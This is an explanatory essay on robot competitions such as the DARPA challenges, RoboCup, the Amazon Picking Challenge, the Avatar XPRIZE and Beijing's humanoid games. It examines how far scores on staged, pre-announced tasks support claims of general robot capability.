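# What robot competitions show about judging general capability from staged tasks

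## What robot competitions test and what their results are taken to show

In a robot competition, organisers set machines a physical task at a fixed place and time and score what they do. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) traces the first international competitions to 1991, when the main American society for AI research began its series. Later contests have sent driverless cars across deserts, walking machines into caverns and humanoids (robots with a human body plan) onto football pitches. Organisers hope to speed up research and to compare machines that would otherwise never be tested under the same conditions. The public mostly hears the results as news about what robots can now do.

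In April 2026 a humanoid robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of about 57 minutes in Lisbon the month before, and the winning robot of 2025 took two hours and 40 minutes. According to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), one robot fell at the start line, and a remote-controlled Honor robot finished ahead of the winner but lost the title under weighted scoring.

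A fast race is no evidence that a robot can open a door or carry a cup of tea, because each of those abilities has to be engineered separately. Du Xiaodi, an engineer on the winning team, was modest about what else the machine had to offer, saying that its structural reliability and liquid cooling might prove useful in industry. One spectator wondered whether a new era had begun. That reaction is natural, because we can safely assume that a person who runs 21 kilometres in under an hour can also do everyday tasks.

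The half marathon was a staged task, meaning one with a prepared site, known rules and a scorer. General capability is the ability to do many tasks, in places and with objects that nobody has prepared. How far success at a staged task supports a claim of general capability depends on the details of the contest, which vary widely.

### The main competitions

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched its Grand Challenge to speed up the development of driverless military vehicles. In March 2004, fifteen finalists set off across the desert and none finished, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*. The best covered about seven and a half miles. The agency's director, quoted in R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage*, recalled this as "quite an achievement" at the time. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course.

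RoboCup, an annual robot football tournament, began in 1997 with a pledge that by 2050 autonomous humanoids would beat the reigning World Cup winners under normal FIFA rules. The gap to human players is still huge, as The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* acknowledges. Humanoids first entered in 2002, in exercises well short of a football match. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) dates the first full game between two humanoid teams to 5 July 2026. Robohub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026) lists Invic of Wuhan University as that year's winner in the small humanoid division and B-Human of Bremen as the winner in the middle division.

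The nuclear accident at Fukushima prompted the DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC), which ran from 2012 to 2015. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017) lists its eight tasks: drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, do a surprise task with a plug or switch, cross rubble and climb stairs. Each team had an hour and two tries, and the organisers counted the better one (Pellerin, 2015, *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*). Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. Their times were 44:28, 50:26 and 55:15, according to *7 Things We Learned After the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Crowe, 2015).

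Amazon's contests tested robots on a warehouse worker's job of taking the right item off a shelf or putting items away. Teams in the first contest, in 2015, knew all 25 products beforehand, but the 26 teams made only 36 correct picks in total and about half scored nothing, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016). Tasks and points changed every year, so the winning totals cannot be compared directly, but the field did improve. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the ten best teams' average picking score rose by 38 per cent in 2016, although the shelves were more cluttered. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2017 winner, a low-cost machine that picked every item on its list.

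The DARPA Subterranean Challenge (SubT) sent groups of robots underground to search for objects such as backpacks, phones and heated dummies that stood in for survivors. A find counted only if the robots placed it within five metres of its true position (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*, 2023). In the 2021 final, two teams tied with 23 of the 40 objects each (Robohub, *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*). The organisers awarded first place to CERBERUS because it had scored its last point earlier in the hour (DARPA, *Subterranean Challenge*, 2021). Kottege's team, CSIRO Data61, came second and reckoned that one more minute or one centimetre would have won it the contest.

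Unlike these competitions, the $10 million ANA Avatar XPRIZE sought robots through which a person could see, touch and act somewhere else (Behnke, Adams and Locke, 2023, *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems*). Entrants therefore built machines without autonomy, and members of the jury operated them.

Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games are the youngest and by far the largest of these events. The first edition, in August 2025, drew 280 teams, according to Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025). A year later there were 666 teams with 2,056 robots. In *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 闫 (2026) counts 21 of the 51 events as imitations of work in factories, hotels, homes and similar settings. The sprint drew most of the attention. The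 2026 mark of 8.64 seconds for 100 metres was much faster than the 2025 time, but sources differ on what that earlier time was. Euronews gives the winning time as 21.50 seconds, whereas Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) puts that year's best at over 12.

| Competition | Task | Who controlled the robot | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
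| Grand Challenge, 2004 | Desert route from Barstow to Primm | No person | No finisher; about 7.5 miles | R&D World |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 132 miles of desert | No person | Stanford, 6 h 53 min | DARPA |
| DRC finals, 2015 | Eight disaster tasks in an hour | Robot and remote operators together | KAIST (South Korea), all eight in 44:28 | Crowe |
| Amazon, 2015 | Pick 12 items in 20 minutes | No person | RBO (Berlin), ten right; 148 of 190 points | Correll and colleagues |
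| Amazon, 2016 | Pick and stow items | No person | Team Delft, 9 of 12 picked | *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* |
| Amazon, 2017 | Pick and stow items | No person | Cartman (Australia), all 9 picked, 14 of 16 stowed | Morrison and colleagues |
| SubT final, 2021 | Find 40 objects underground in an hour | Robots with one human supervisor | CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, 23 each | Robohub |
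| Avatar XPRIZE final, 2022 | Ten tasks in 25 minutes | A judge in another room | NimbRo (Bonn), all ten in 5:50 | Behnke and colleagues |
| Humanoid Games, 2025 | 100-metre sprint | Winner autonomous, rivals remote-controlled | Tiangong, 21.50 s | Euronews |
| RoboCup, 2026 | Football | No person | First full match between humanoid teams | RoboCup |
| Humanoid Games, 2026 | 100-metre sprint | Most track events required full autonomy | Tiangong Ultra, 8.64 s | Global Times |

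### Degrees of control

Full autonomy means that no person influences the robot during the run, although people may do a great deal of preparation beforehand. RoboCup football works this way. UT Austin (2026), whose team played in Incheon, explains that the programmers wrote the coordination software in advance and that the robots then found the ball, moved about the field and adapted to opponents by themselves.

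Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance, is at the opposite end. In the Avatar XPRIZE final, a judge had 45 minutes to learn each team's controls and then carried out the mission through the robot. NimbRo's robot averaged 35 seconds per task, not much slower than a person doing the same tasks by hand. That is strong evidence about cameras, gloves, force feedback and network links, but not about a robot's judgement, because the judge decided which canister felt heavy and which stone felt rough.

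The DRC lay in between, with supervised autonomy, in which the robot plans and carries out parts of the task while a person picks targets, approves plans or corrects errors. Gill Pratt, who ran the programme, told reporters that the machines had autonomy "at the task level, not at the mission level". A robot could open a door by itself once an operator had told it to, and would then wait for the next order. Krotkov and colleagues describe how the organisers degraded the link between operators and robots to encourage this kind of autonomy. SubT went further and let only one person communicate with a whole fleet.

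People can also help a robot physically, such as by lifting it after a fall or restarting it. Any human assistance during a run is called an intervention. DRC teams could call for a reset after a fall, but they lost ten minutes, a sixth of their time, if they did.

### Why roboticists trust a contest more than a video

Robotics groups have long tested their own robots in their own labs, on tasks they chose themselves. In *Robot Competitions* (2006), Sven Behnke, whose Freiburg group fielded an earlier NimbRo team at RoboCup, argued that such results are nearly worthless for comparison. He objected above all to "proof by video", because a robot that works once on film may fail on the next attempt or under slightly less controlled conditions, and the viewer cannot tell whether it would.

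A competition removes several of these freedoms. Every team faces the same task, away from its own lab, at a time set by someone else. Behnke concluded that well-designed competitions make ideal benchmarks, which are fixed tasks and scoring methods that people use to compare systems or track progress. Anderson and colleagues are more critical, but they grant that competitions have the advantage of showing failures in public, since researchers seldom publish them.

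Contests reveal failures that a promotional film would leave out. In the first Amazon challenge, two teams set up their robots but could not get them working well enough to attempt a run. At the Avatar final, the robot took a significant time to start moving in 32 per cent of the runs, even though the teams were experienced and had passed two rounds of selection.

Behnke also responded to the worry that football is partly luck. Team Osaka had just won RoboCup's award for the best humanoid for the third year running, and he took this as a sign that the tournament measures something objective. The streak is fair evidence that the ranking was more than chance, but it doesn't show what Osaka was best at beyond RoboCup itself.

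Sun, Falco and colleagues (2021), in *Research Challenges and Progress in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competitions*, compare contests that prescribe the task with contests that let teams demonstrate whatever they like. Free demonstrations are hardly comparable with one another. Prescribing a task makes comparison possible, but teams usually over-engineer for it or work around the rules.

Behnke himself cautions that competitions evaluate entire systems, so when one robot beats another, it is often unclear which part made the difference. The loser may have lost because of a vision error, a poor choice of action, or a motor failure. He therefore wanted organisers to add separate tests for subsystems.

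KAIST's victory in the DRC illustrates the difficulty. Its robot, DRC-Hubo, could walk on two legs or kneel and roll on wheels, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How KAIST DRC-HUBO won DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Crowe credits the win to the wheels, a rotating torso, extra-long arms and a simplified vision system, but the score of eight points doesn't show how much each contributed. Anyone who cites the result as evidence about walking robots would need to know how much of the course the robot covered on wheels. The Amazon data are even harder to interpret, because Correll and colleagues found that teams got comparable results from "almost orthogonal approaches" and that the winner used no motion planning software.

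### From a score to a general claim

Some officials and commentators draw broad conclusions from competition results. Liu Weiliang, of Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, said that performance on the field at the 2026 Games "provides evidence of commercial viability" and that there is no need to rebuild the test environment afterwards. Global Times cited unnamed analysts who called the Games an all-round benchmark of a robot's performance.

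People who build robots tend to claim less for competition results. After KAIST's team won two million dollars, its leader, JunHo Oh, said the prize did not make their robot, DRC-Hubo, the best in the world. *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026) cites experts who say humanoids are still used mostly for demonstrations, performances and research.

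The disagreement is about validity, which is how far a score supports a particular claim that people draw from it. The 8.64-second sprint is excellent evidence that a machine can cover 100 metres of prepared track faster than Usain Bolt did. It is poor evidence even that the machine can run safely, because the time excludes what happens after the finish. Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes the champion crashing into a padded barrier after the line, staff spraying fallen robots with fire extinguishers, and stretchers for almost the whole field.

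Reliability is the narrower question of how consistently the same system would get the same score if it were tested again. The Avatar final is a small example. Its best twelve teams ran on two days, and four of them completed all ten tasks at least once, but only two did so on both days. The final table kept each team's better run, so it shows all four with ten tasks.

A third weakness is overfitting to the course, in which a team tunes its robot to the details of one test, so the score overstates how well the robot performs elsewhere. One of Amazon's 25 products was a rubber duck, which the supplier sometimes shipped in a plastic bag and sometimes without one. The bag greatly affected whether robots could recognise the duck, and the organisers let each team choose which version to use. A robot that has learned to recognise only the unbagged duck can earn full points but fail in a warehouse,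 where the team can't choose the packaging.

Liu's claim can be taken apart in the same way. In the restaurant contest at the 2026 Games, robots picked up a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turned the dial to five minutes, losing points if they missed by more than one. Suppose that a robot earns full marks. To get from there to "robots of this kind can work in restaurants", all of the following have to be true:

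1. The robot has learned to use a microwave, and its team did not merely rehearse with the snack, counter and dial that it knew were coming.
2. The robot would still cope if the organisers swapped the microwave or moved it without warning.
3. The robot worked out the movements, rather than a person with a controller.
4. If a person did help, the scoring took off enough to reflect it.
5. The points went to things a restaurant needs, and the team found no cheaper way to collect them. Anderson and colleagues warn that competition rules tacitly encourage special-purpose solutions.
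6. The robot would earn much the same marks on another day.
7. The skill extends to the rest of the job, and to kitchens that nobody has laid out for a contest.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and a higher score does not make up for the failure. Organisers can address most of them in the rules they write before the event. The last is harder because it concerns places where no organiser is present. Jonathan Hurst, a roboticist at Oregon State University, would look for the answer outside competitions, in warehouses and factories where humanoids work autonomously for hours and do enough useful work to justify their cost.

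Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, also doubts that success in controlled settings carries over to new ones. He said that with enough training data, success rates in a controlled setting can approach 100 per cent, but they can fall sharply once the object or the surroundings change. He proposed a capability milestone, meaning a stated result that would count as proof that machines have reached some level of ability. His milestone is a robot that can be put down in an unfamiliar place and complete about 80 per cent of everyday tasks from simple spoken or written instructions. He thinks this could come within two or three years, and within ten at the latest. As stated, the milestone does not specify which tasks count as everyday or who chooses the place, and a manufacturer and a sceptic would probably settle both questions differently.

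## How teams prepare for a course they already know

Competition teams usually know months ahead what the tasks are, roughly what the objects look like and how the organisers will award points, and they build their robots for those conditions. Wang's robot would have to cope in a place that nobody had prepared it for, which competition robots rarely have to do.

The valve task in the DARPA Robotics Challenge illustrates how much it helps to know the course in advance. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' accounts of how much their robots did by themselves and why things went wrong. It also describes the most autonomy anyone could have expected, which no robot in the contest achieved. An operator would order the robot to turn valve 204 counterclockwise. The robot would find the valve on a map of the building, then choose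 and adapt the most suitable plan from a library covering many types of valve.

Teams knew beforehand the type of valve, the kind of door handle, the model of vehicle and the general nature of the surprise task. A programmer could therefore write one plan for the valve and leave its position and size to be filled in during the run. An operator usually pointed out the valve to the robot. On many robots, software then used camera and laser data to refine the position and measure the size, and the robot carried out the planned movements. Atkeson and colleagues call most of the plan libraries trivial, with a single plan for the task at hand, although CHIMP, one of two Carnegie Mellon entries, had much richer ones.

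This meant the robot did not have to recognise the type of valve, work out how it turns, or choose a grip, because people had settled all of that months earlier. A point on this task is good evidence that the robot can turn that type of valve once someone has shown it where to look. The library held only one plan, so the robot would probably have failed on a valve with a different handle.

Knowing the course also affected which parts the robots attempted. In the rubble task, teams could either cross tilted cinder blocks or get through loose debris. Wheeled robots, including KAIST's DRC-Hubo, took the debris, and every two-legged robot that got that far took the blocks. KAIST's eight points are therefore no evidence that its robot could walk over rough ground.

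### Two hours with the route of the Grand Challenge

DARPA wanted vehicles that could cross terrain they had not rehearsed on, so in 2005 it kept the course of its desert race secret until two hours before the start. Each team then received a computer file that, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, listed 2,935 GPS waypoints, on average 237 feet apart, along with speed limits and the width of the corridor the robots had to stay in.

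Even at this late stage, the file removed a large part of the problem. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, who built the winning car at Stanford with Volkswagen and other partners, explain in *Stanley* (2006) that no robot had to plan a route across the desert, and that the race mainly tested whether a robot could find the road and avoid obstacles at speed. DARPA also simplified the task by announcing beforehand that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could cover the whole course, which let teams concentrate on software. When a faster robot caught up with a slower one, officials stopped the slower one so that the other could drive round it as a stationary obstacle.

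Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, which entered two robots called Sandstorm and H1ghlander, had spent months preparing for those two hours. Thirteen route editors, three speed setters, three managers, a statistician and a strategist sat in a mobile office near the start. Their database held 1.8 terabytes of satellite and aerial photographs, elevation models and laser scans of roads. The team had driven nearly 3,000 miles around the Mojave to gather material for it, without knowing which roads DARPA would pick.

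When the file arrived, the Red Team's software laid the course over these images. It turned the corners into curves, calculated a safe speed for each and capped speeds at limits the team had worked out in desert trials. It then cut the route into segments, and a manager gave one to each editor. The editors adjusted the line through tight turns as a racing driver would and moved it away from cliff edges. They marked stretches near gates, washouts and underpasses as slow, and gave paved roads and dry lake beds the highest speeds. At least four people looked at every part of the route. The team leader, William Whittaker, decided that H1ghlander should finish in 6.3 hours and Sandstorm in 7.0, and the software changed the speeds to match.

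Stanford prepared the route with software alone, without human editors. The software added waypoints in the bends, where the route file was too coarse. It shifted the points to smooth the path while keeping them inside the corridor, then drew a continuous curve through them. It gave each point the lowest of three speeds: DARPA's limit, the highest speed at which the car could safely take the bend, and the highest speed from which it could still brake for whatever came next. For bends, the team allowed a sideways acceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared. Sideways acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the radius, so a bend with a radius of 50 metres limited the car to about 6 metres per second, or 14 miles an hour. The calculation took about 20 seconds on a laptop, and the team gave the robot no other information about the course.

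| Robot | People edited the route | Ordered time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley (Stanford) | No | – | 6 h 54 min |
| Sandstorm (Red Team) | Yes | 7 h | 7 h 5 min |
| H1ghlander (Red Team) | Yes | 6 h 18 min | 7 h 14 min |

Sandstorm finished within about five minutes of the time Whittaker had ordered. This suggests that people largely decided its pace for the seven-hour run before the start. H1ghlander lost engine power during the race and finished almost an hour behind schedule. If it had kept to its schedule, it would have beaten Stanley, the winner, by more than half an hour.

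Stanford's victory shows that a team could win without 13 route editors, but the editors may still have helped the Red Team. Neither of the Red Team's robots drove the course with an unedited route, and Stanford's car had different sensors and software, so the results don't isolate the effect of editing. Many other teams copied DARPA's file to their robots unchanged, but they differed from the Red Team in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

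The most valuable human planning was probably DARPA's. Its officials had chosen a route that a vehicle could drive, marked it out and set speed limits, which helped every team. Stanley drove 68.2 per cent of the course at speeds calculated beforehand from DARPA's limits or the cap for bends. Over the other 31.8 per cent, it slowed down in response to conditions it met on the way, usually because the ground was rough or steep (18.1 per cent of the course) or the camera software found no clear road far enough ahead (13.1 per cent).

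Stanley drove an average of 74 centimetres to one side of the centre line of the corridor DARPA had marked, nearly always because of obstacles. On a narrow mountain pass, the hardest section of the race, a bank of earth reached well into the corridor. Stanley kept an average of 66 centimetres to the right of the centre there, and Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving that much further left would have been fatal in many places. A robot that blindly followed the GPS points would probably not have finished. They also estimate that without its camera Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes to finish, and so might have lost the race.

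The result therefore supports the claim that Stanley could follow a desert road for 132 miles without help once people had given it the route and speed limits. It doesn't show that Stanley could find its own way across a desert, because DARPA had planned the route.

Stanford had rehearsed too, but for desert roads in general. The team measured how far the car could drive before a person had to take over. The average rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005, and nobody had to take over in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event. To set how much the car slowed down on bumpy ground, the team recorded a person driving over rugged terrain and chose settings that reproduced the driver's speeds as closely as possible. The team also relied on rocks, bushes and fence posts mostly being at the sides of desert roads, so a car that stays in the middle avoids most of them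 without having to detect them.

Some late choices were more specific to the event. Stanley carried a radar that had proved very good at detecting large obstacles such as abandoned vehicles. The team did not use it in the race, partly because its software driver kept causing trouble and partly because, after the qualifying event, they expected large obstacles to be rare where the robots drove fast. This was sensible for winning the race, but it would be a strange decision for a car that had to drive on any desert road.

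### What practice on replicas failed to catch

Teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge had much longer than two hours. Several practised in copies of the course but still met unexpected problems in the finals. KAIST told Atkeson and colleagues that it had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. CHIMP had problems with variations in friction. WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, had to change several settings that had been stable throughout its tests, perhaps because its robot was running on a battery for the first time. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the level of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain.

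Small differences like these matter because a rehearsed movement depends on many numerical assumptions that nobody has written down. A longer drill bit touches the wall earlier in the movement. If the ground is 4 centimetres lower than the robot's estimate, the robot begins to shift its weight while its foot is still in the air. A person would adjust to either without noticing, but a robot adjusts only if its programmers anticipated the case or gave it a general way to react to surprises.

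Teams also missed ordinary programming errors when they practised on replicas. Three of the leading teams, WPI-CMU, MIT and the Florida institute IHMC, had tested extensively in simulation and on real robots in copies of the course, but all three still had bugs that caused falls or poor performance at the finals. IHMC had taken particular care over its software, but a bug still helped cause a fall on the stairs on the first day. Atkeson and colleagues had seen a similar problem in an earlier DARPA project on legged locomotion, where behaviours that worked perfectly in the lab became erratic on a supposedly identical setup at DARPA's test site.

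Relying on the announced conditions could be as risky as relying on the objects. Organisers had told the teams when the link between robot and operators would be good and when it would be poor. Atkeson and colleagues understand that CHIMP lost contact during the driving task, when full communication was scheduled, and crashed the car. They point out that the team could easily have programmed the robot to stop by itself. Their own team, WPI-CMU, lost contact for at least six minutes in front of the stairs and had no program ready for that either.

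Most of these explanations come from the teams themselves, who would find it easier to blame equipment, such as a drill bit, than their own design. The reports are still believable because Atkeson and colleagues include their own team's mistakes and several teams describe the same pattern.

If a slightly longer drill bit can cause trouble, success with one drill is weak evidence about drills in general. However, the DRC finals were never an exact repeat of the practice course. KAIST completed all eight tasks, so its robot and operators must have coped with some differences they had not rehearsed. A DRC point is therefore stronger evidence of capability than the same performance in the team's own replica, where someone could keep adjusting the settings until it worked.

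Some preparation did not depend on the details of the course. WPI-CMU wrote software that estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and stopped the robot if it seemed about to push itself over. In a rehearsal, the robot's padded head cage caught on a door frame, and the software kept both feet on the ground until the operator could fix the problem. The software prevented several falls in practice and at the finals, where the robot never fell and performed much the same on both days. Software of this kind should be just as useful at a door the team has never seen, unlike a way of walking tuned to one particular door.

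### Sample objects five months ahead

The organisers of the Avatar XPRIZE, which tested people working through robots, also disclosed a lot in advance. Until 2022 they had released only general guidelines about the types of task in the final, but in June of that year they sent teams the actual tasks, the scoring criteria and sample objects. Hauser, Watson and colleagues (2024) report in *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* that teams had about five months to adapt their systems before the November final, and that the samples were "very similar" to the objects on the course. Their account is frank, but they had a stake in the event, as the group includes team members, judges and two of the organisers.

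Some teams made small adaptations for a specific task. In the last task, the operator had to pick out a rough stone from behind a curtain by touch. Team Northeastern's gripper could not convey such a fine texture to the operator's fingertips, so the team put a microphone near the robot's hand, and the operator recognised the stone partly by its scratching sound. Another team, AVATRINA, measured the surface with a depth sensor and let the operator feel its shape through a virtual stylus, without the robot touching the stone. Both solutions were clever, but the problem was much easier to solve because the teams knew months ahead that they would have to find a rough stone among smooth ones.

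The winning team, NimbRo, prepared the judges who would operate its robot as thoroughly as the robot itself. The judges' 45 minutes of training took place in a room without the competition objects, so the team brought its own copies, according to *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023). The team set aside 24 minutes for specific competition tasks, including ten for the stones and five for the drill. For those two tasks, it told the judge which strategies its own experts had found to work best. The team recognised that judges might have understood the system better if they had explored it freely, but there was too little time. It had drawn up the training plan about eight weeks before the final and tested it on people who had never used the robot.

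NimbRo also learned from its first scored run. After completing the course comfortably on the first day, the team greatly increased the robot's maximum driving speed for the second day and encouraged the new judge to take risks. The long drive across the arena then took 32 seconds instead of a minute, and the total time fell from 8:15 to 5:50. Tasks that involved little driving mostly took about as long as before. *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023), another account by the team, mentions larger changes since the semifinals, such as battery power for the robot and a movable operator station.

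Hauser and colleagues conclude that the late change of format favoured "larger, well-funded teams willing to fine-tune their system to the Finals course", and that the best robots met the needs of the competition exactly, without exceeding them. The rankings changed a great deal between the semifinals and the final. Pollen Robotics rose from twelfth to second, and iCub, a walking robot that had come second, fell to fourteenth. Factors other than fine-tuning could also explain these changes. The final had different scoring and required wireless robots, and several teams had trouble with the network. The iCub team had been tested in its own lab in the semifinals and had less experience with the competition network, and its robot broke down after a collision.

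The final was hard even though teams knew the tasks in advance. Behnke and colleagues report that operators from the twelve best teams completed the drill task in only 42 per cent of runs and the stone task in 25 per cent. This was partly because many runs ended before reaching those tasks, but even operators who attempted the drill task succeeded only 67 per cent of the time. Failure on a known course is quite informative, since a team that can't get a robot to use a drill after five months with a nearly identical one is unlikely to do better with a drill it has never seen. Success is harder to interpret, because it may come from a general ability to use tools or from five months spent on that drill.

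For future contests, Hauser and colleagues suggest withholding the details until a few days before the event, or announcing many more tasks than the organisers will use. Either would give teams less reason to build for one particular task. The second would still let them practise, but they would have to prepare for a wider range of tasks.

### When rehearsal is ordinary engineering

Engineers can fairly reply that a contest that banned all preparation would be less realistic than one that allowed it. Competent people rehearse before any important job, and working robots seldom enter unmapped places. Companies that run driverless taxis map the streets before they carry passengers, and factories install robots around parts whose dimensions they know. Even the imaginary robot that can find and turn valve 204 has a map of the building.

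The reply is convincing when the eventual user would have the same information as the team and the resources to use it in the same way. The Red Team had 21 people work for two hours, or about 40 hours of labour, to prepare for a seven-hour drive, in addition to 3,000 miles of reconnaissance. For a single delivery, that is far more work than driving the truck. An army might still accept it to keep soldiers off a dangerous road, and if it sent trucks down the same road every day, it could reuse the edited route. In that case, a robot that relies on an edited route is a good product, and the contest result is a fair guide to how it would perform.

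The place also has to stay as it was, or the robot has to detect the change. Scientific American observes that no map of a desert road is entirely up to date. Stanley coped by combining the file with that day's sensor readings. Many of the DRC behaviours did not do this, at least for the differences that mattered. A company using them in a real building would have to keep it very close to the replica, and few buildings other than factories change that little.

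Rehearsing on a known course is harder to defend when the purpose is disaster response, as it was in the DRC. The owner of a damaged nuclear plant would probably have drawings and a list of valves, so a team could reasonably prepare a plan for each type of valve. But the team would not know beforehand what an explosion had moved, which floors were wet or where the debris lay, and it would have no time to build a replica and practise in it for months. Atkeson and colleagues judged that none of the robots could have dealt with a site as complex and difficult as Fukushima Daiichi.

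The reply does not support a claim of general capability, because that claim is that the robot can manage without this kind of preparation. A narrower claim may hold if it mentions the preparation. Suppose that a robot from the restaurant contest at the 2026 Games can heat a snack in any kitchen after its makers have spent a week there. That might be worth paying for, and a restaurant owner could work out whether it justified the cost of the week. Claiming that the robot could do the same without that week would require different evidence.

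It is often hard to tell from a score whether a team prepared for one course or for a class of places, since either kind of preparation can earn full marks. The surest way to find out is to change something after the preparation is over. The organisers of SubT did this by hiding their course, and researchers now do it when they audit learned policies, the programs that turn a robot's camera images and instructions into movements.

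## What happens when the test is hidden or changed

Organisers can keep a test unfamiliar by hiding the course, placing objects at random, bringing objects the teams have never seen, adding a surprise task, or moving the contest from a model room to a real site. Each method withholds one kind of information, and teams can still prepare for everything else.

| Method | Example | What teams did not know | What they could still prepare for |
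|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden course | SubT final, 2021 | Layout, obstacles and where the objects were | Three kinds of underground terrain and ten types of object |
| Random placement | Amazon, 2015 | Which of five shelf layouts they would get | All 25 products and the shelf |
| Unseen objects | Amazon, 2017 | Half of the items, until shortly before the run | The other half, and storage boxes of their own design |
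| Surprise task | DRC finals, 2015 | One task in eight | The other seven |
| Real site | Humanoid Games firefighting, 2026 | Weather, light, and which valves and hazards they would meet | The kinds of job, such as using an extinguisher |

### SubT's hidden course

DARPA gave SubT teams no map and kept their members off the course before and during each event. The supervisor outside could communicate with the robots only while a radio link held, and the signal seldom reached far beyond the entrance, according to *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021), an account by the CoSTAR team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and its partners. The robots therefore had to explore most of the course by themselves.

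The objects were much less of a surprise, because DARPA announced the types before each round. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (Rouček, Pecka and colleagues, 2021) lists them. Every round had backpacks, phones and dummies. The first, in a coal mine in 2019, added drills and fire extinguishers, and the second, in a nuclear plant in 2020, added air vents and sources of carbon dioxide. DARPA cancelled a third round in a natural cave, but the ropes and helmets planned for it appeared in the 2021 final, along with all the earlier objects and a translucent cube. Teams could train their image recognition on most of these objects long before the final. A point in SubT is therefore good evidence that robots can search a new place for types of object their team was told about in advance, but not that they could recognise other types.

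DARPA also limited how many finds a team could report. Without a limit, a team could have reported every suspicious shape, or reported one backpack at a dozen positions until one fell within the permitted five metres. In the final, teams had 45 reports for 40 objects. CERBERUS used all 45 and scored 23 points, so almost half of its reports earned nothing. For the earlier rounds, which had 20 objects, Agha and colleagues give the limit as 25 reports, and Rouček and colleagues give it as 40.

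The final took place in a large cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, where DARPA combined the mine, city and cave environments into one course. A sloping tunnel led from the only entrance to a sharp turn and then to three openings, one into each section, and the sections also connected further in. A team that had specialised in one environment would have met obstacles from the others, such as staircases in the city section or narrow passages in the cave section.

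Success in the earlier rounds was a poor guide to results in the final. Team Explorer had won in the coal mine and CoSTAR in the nuclear plant, but they came fourth and fifth in Louisville, with 17 and 13 points. CERBERUS tied for the highest score, although its walking robots had struggled on the slippery floor of the mine. The rankings may have changed for reasons other than the mix of environments, because teams had one to two years to improve between events, and CERBERUS had replaced its walking robots with a newer model.

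DARPA took further precautions that week, as Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues on the winning team describe in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*. Each team had two half-hour practice runs, with 20 objects in each. DARPA rearranged the course after both and barred teams from reusing their maps. On the day of the final, it isolated teams until they had run so that they could not learn from one another. It also added unannounced moving obstacles, including an opening that closed after a robot stepped through and an object that dropped from the ceiling as a robot passed.

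CERBERUS still learned from the practice runs that the course began with a narrow tunnel, where launching flying robots would be risky and of little use. It also used the runs to try two software configurations, and chose settings close to the first day's for the final. These advantages were small compared with having a copy of the course, but they meant the final was not completely unfamiliar.

Because the course was secret, CERBERUS could not practise on a replica, as DRC teams had. It held at least one field test a month and kept changing the location, expressly to avoid overfitting to one site. Between 2018 and 2021 it spent 86 days at 15 sites, including mines, bunkers and caves, in four countries. At each site it set up a mock entrance gate, hid the announced objects and ran a full mission. The team was therefore preparing for underground sites in general, which is what a rescue service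 would need.

CERBERUS still made mistakes in the parts of the test it knew about. DARPA had specified that a gas concentration of 3,000 parts per million marked a find, but the team set its detectors to 1,500 in the hope of noticing leaks from further away. One robot then sent 30 gas alerts in five minutes, which the supervisor had to work through. The team scored nothing between the 15th and 33rd minutes, at least partly because of these alerts. Later the team launched a drone to explore the upper part of the cave, but the drone began exploring the space above the starting area instead, and a safety pilot had to land it.

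SubT supports the fairly broad claim that, with one supervisor, the best teams' robots could find more than half of a known set of objects in an hour, in underground spaces that nobody had mapped for them. The claim doesn't extend to rescue work as a whole, because robots earned points only for locating things and never had to free a survivor or carry anything out.

### One surprise among eight tasks

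DARPA had used surprise on a smaller scale six years earlier, at the DRC finals. According to Gizmag, the surprise task was meant to stop teams from programming the whole course into their robots beforehand. NASA JPL's *RoboSimian Drives, Walks and Drills in Robotics Finals* says the task was throwing a switch on an electrical panel one day and moving a plug from one socket to another on the other.

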